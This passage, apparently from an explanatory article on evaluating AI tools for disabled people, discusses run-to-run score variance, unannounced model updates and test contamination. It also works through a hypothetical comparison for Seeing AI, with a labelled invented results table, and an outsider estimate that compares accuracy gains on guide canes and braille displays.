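Scores also vary by chance. When Huq and colleagues ran identical set-ups three times, the best and worst accessibility scores differed by 6.6 points on average, more than the 4-point gain from the skill. Developers can also change a model without announcing it. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), which compares accounts of disability by models and by Reddit users, limits its findings to the versions and dates tested. Public tests can also end up in training data, so AIMAC varies its prompts.

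A with-and-without comparison like the one Google's researchers made for the Euphonia recordings would isolate a programme's effect. For Seeing AI, the company could leave videos from blind people out of one version of its new model, then test both versions and the old model on other blind people's photographs. In an invented example, the results might be:

| Model | Products identified correctly |
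|---|---|
| Old model | 75% |
| New model without the videos | 84% |
| New model with the videos | 90% |

Nine points of the improvement would come from general progress and six from the videos. Training a large model twice is expensive, but the company could make the comparison during post-training, which costs less. It should also ask blind people to use the whole app with their own cameras, because a test on a fixed set of photographs cannot measure whether the app has become better at guiding people as they take them.

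Outsiders cannot retrain a company's model, but they could estimate the effect of new training data by comparing gains in accuracy on objects that the company targeted with gains on similar objects that it did not. Suppose a developer announced that it had added pictures of guide canes to its training data but not pictures of braille displays. If accuracy then rose by 20 points for guide canes and 8 for braille displays, the 12-point difference would be a rough estimate of the added pictures' effect. The estimate would be reliable only if accuracy on the two kinds of object had been improving at a similar rate before, so outsiders would need test results from several earlier versions.
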